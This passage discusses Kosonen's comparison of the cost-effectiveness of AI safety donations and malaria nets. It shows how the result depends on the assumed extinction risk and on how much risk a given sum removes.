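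Kosonen's comparison of AI safety with malaria nets depends heavily on how much of the risk a given sum removes, which nobody has measured. According to the *Summary*, Kosonen assumes a deliberately low 0.1% risk of extinction from AI this century, and that $1 billion removes a hundredth of it. A $10,000 donation then lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, which is worth 0.8 present lives, while the same money spent on malaria nets saves 2.5. Counting only present lives, AI safety does better than nets once the risk exceeds about 0.3%, and at 10% the donation is worth 80 lives. But if $1 billion removes only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the donation is worth 0.8 lives even at 10%, which is again fewer than the nets save.
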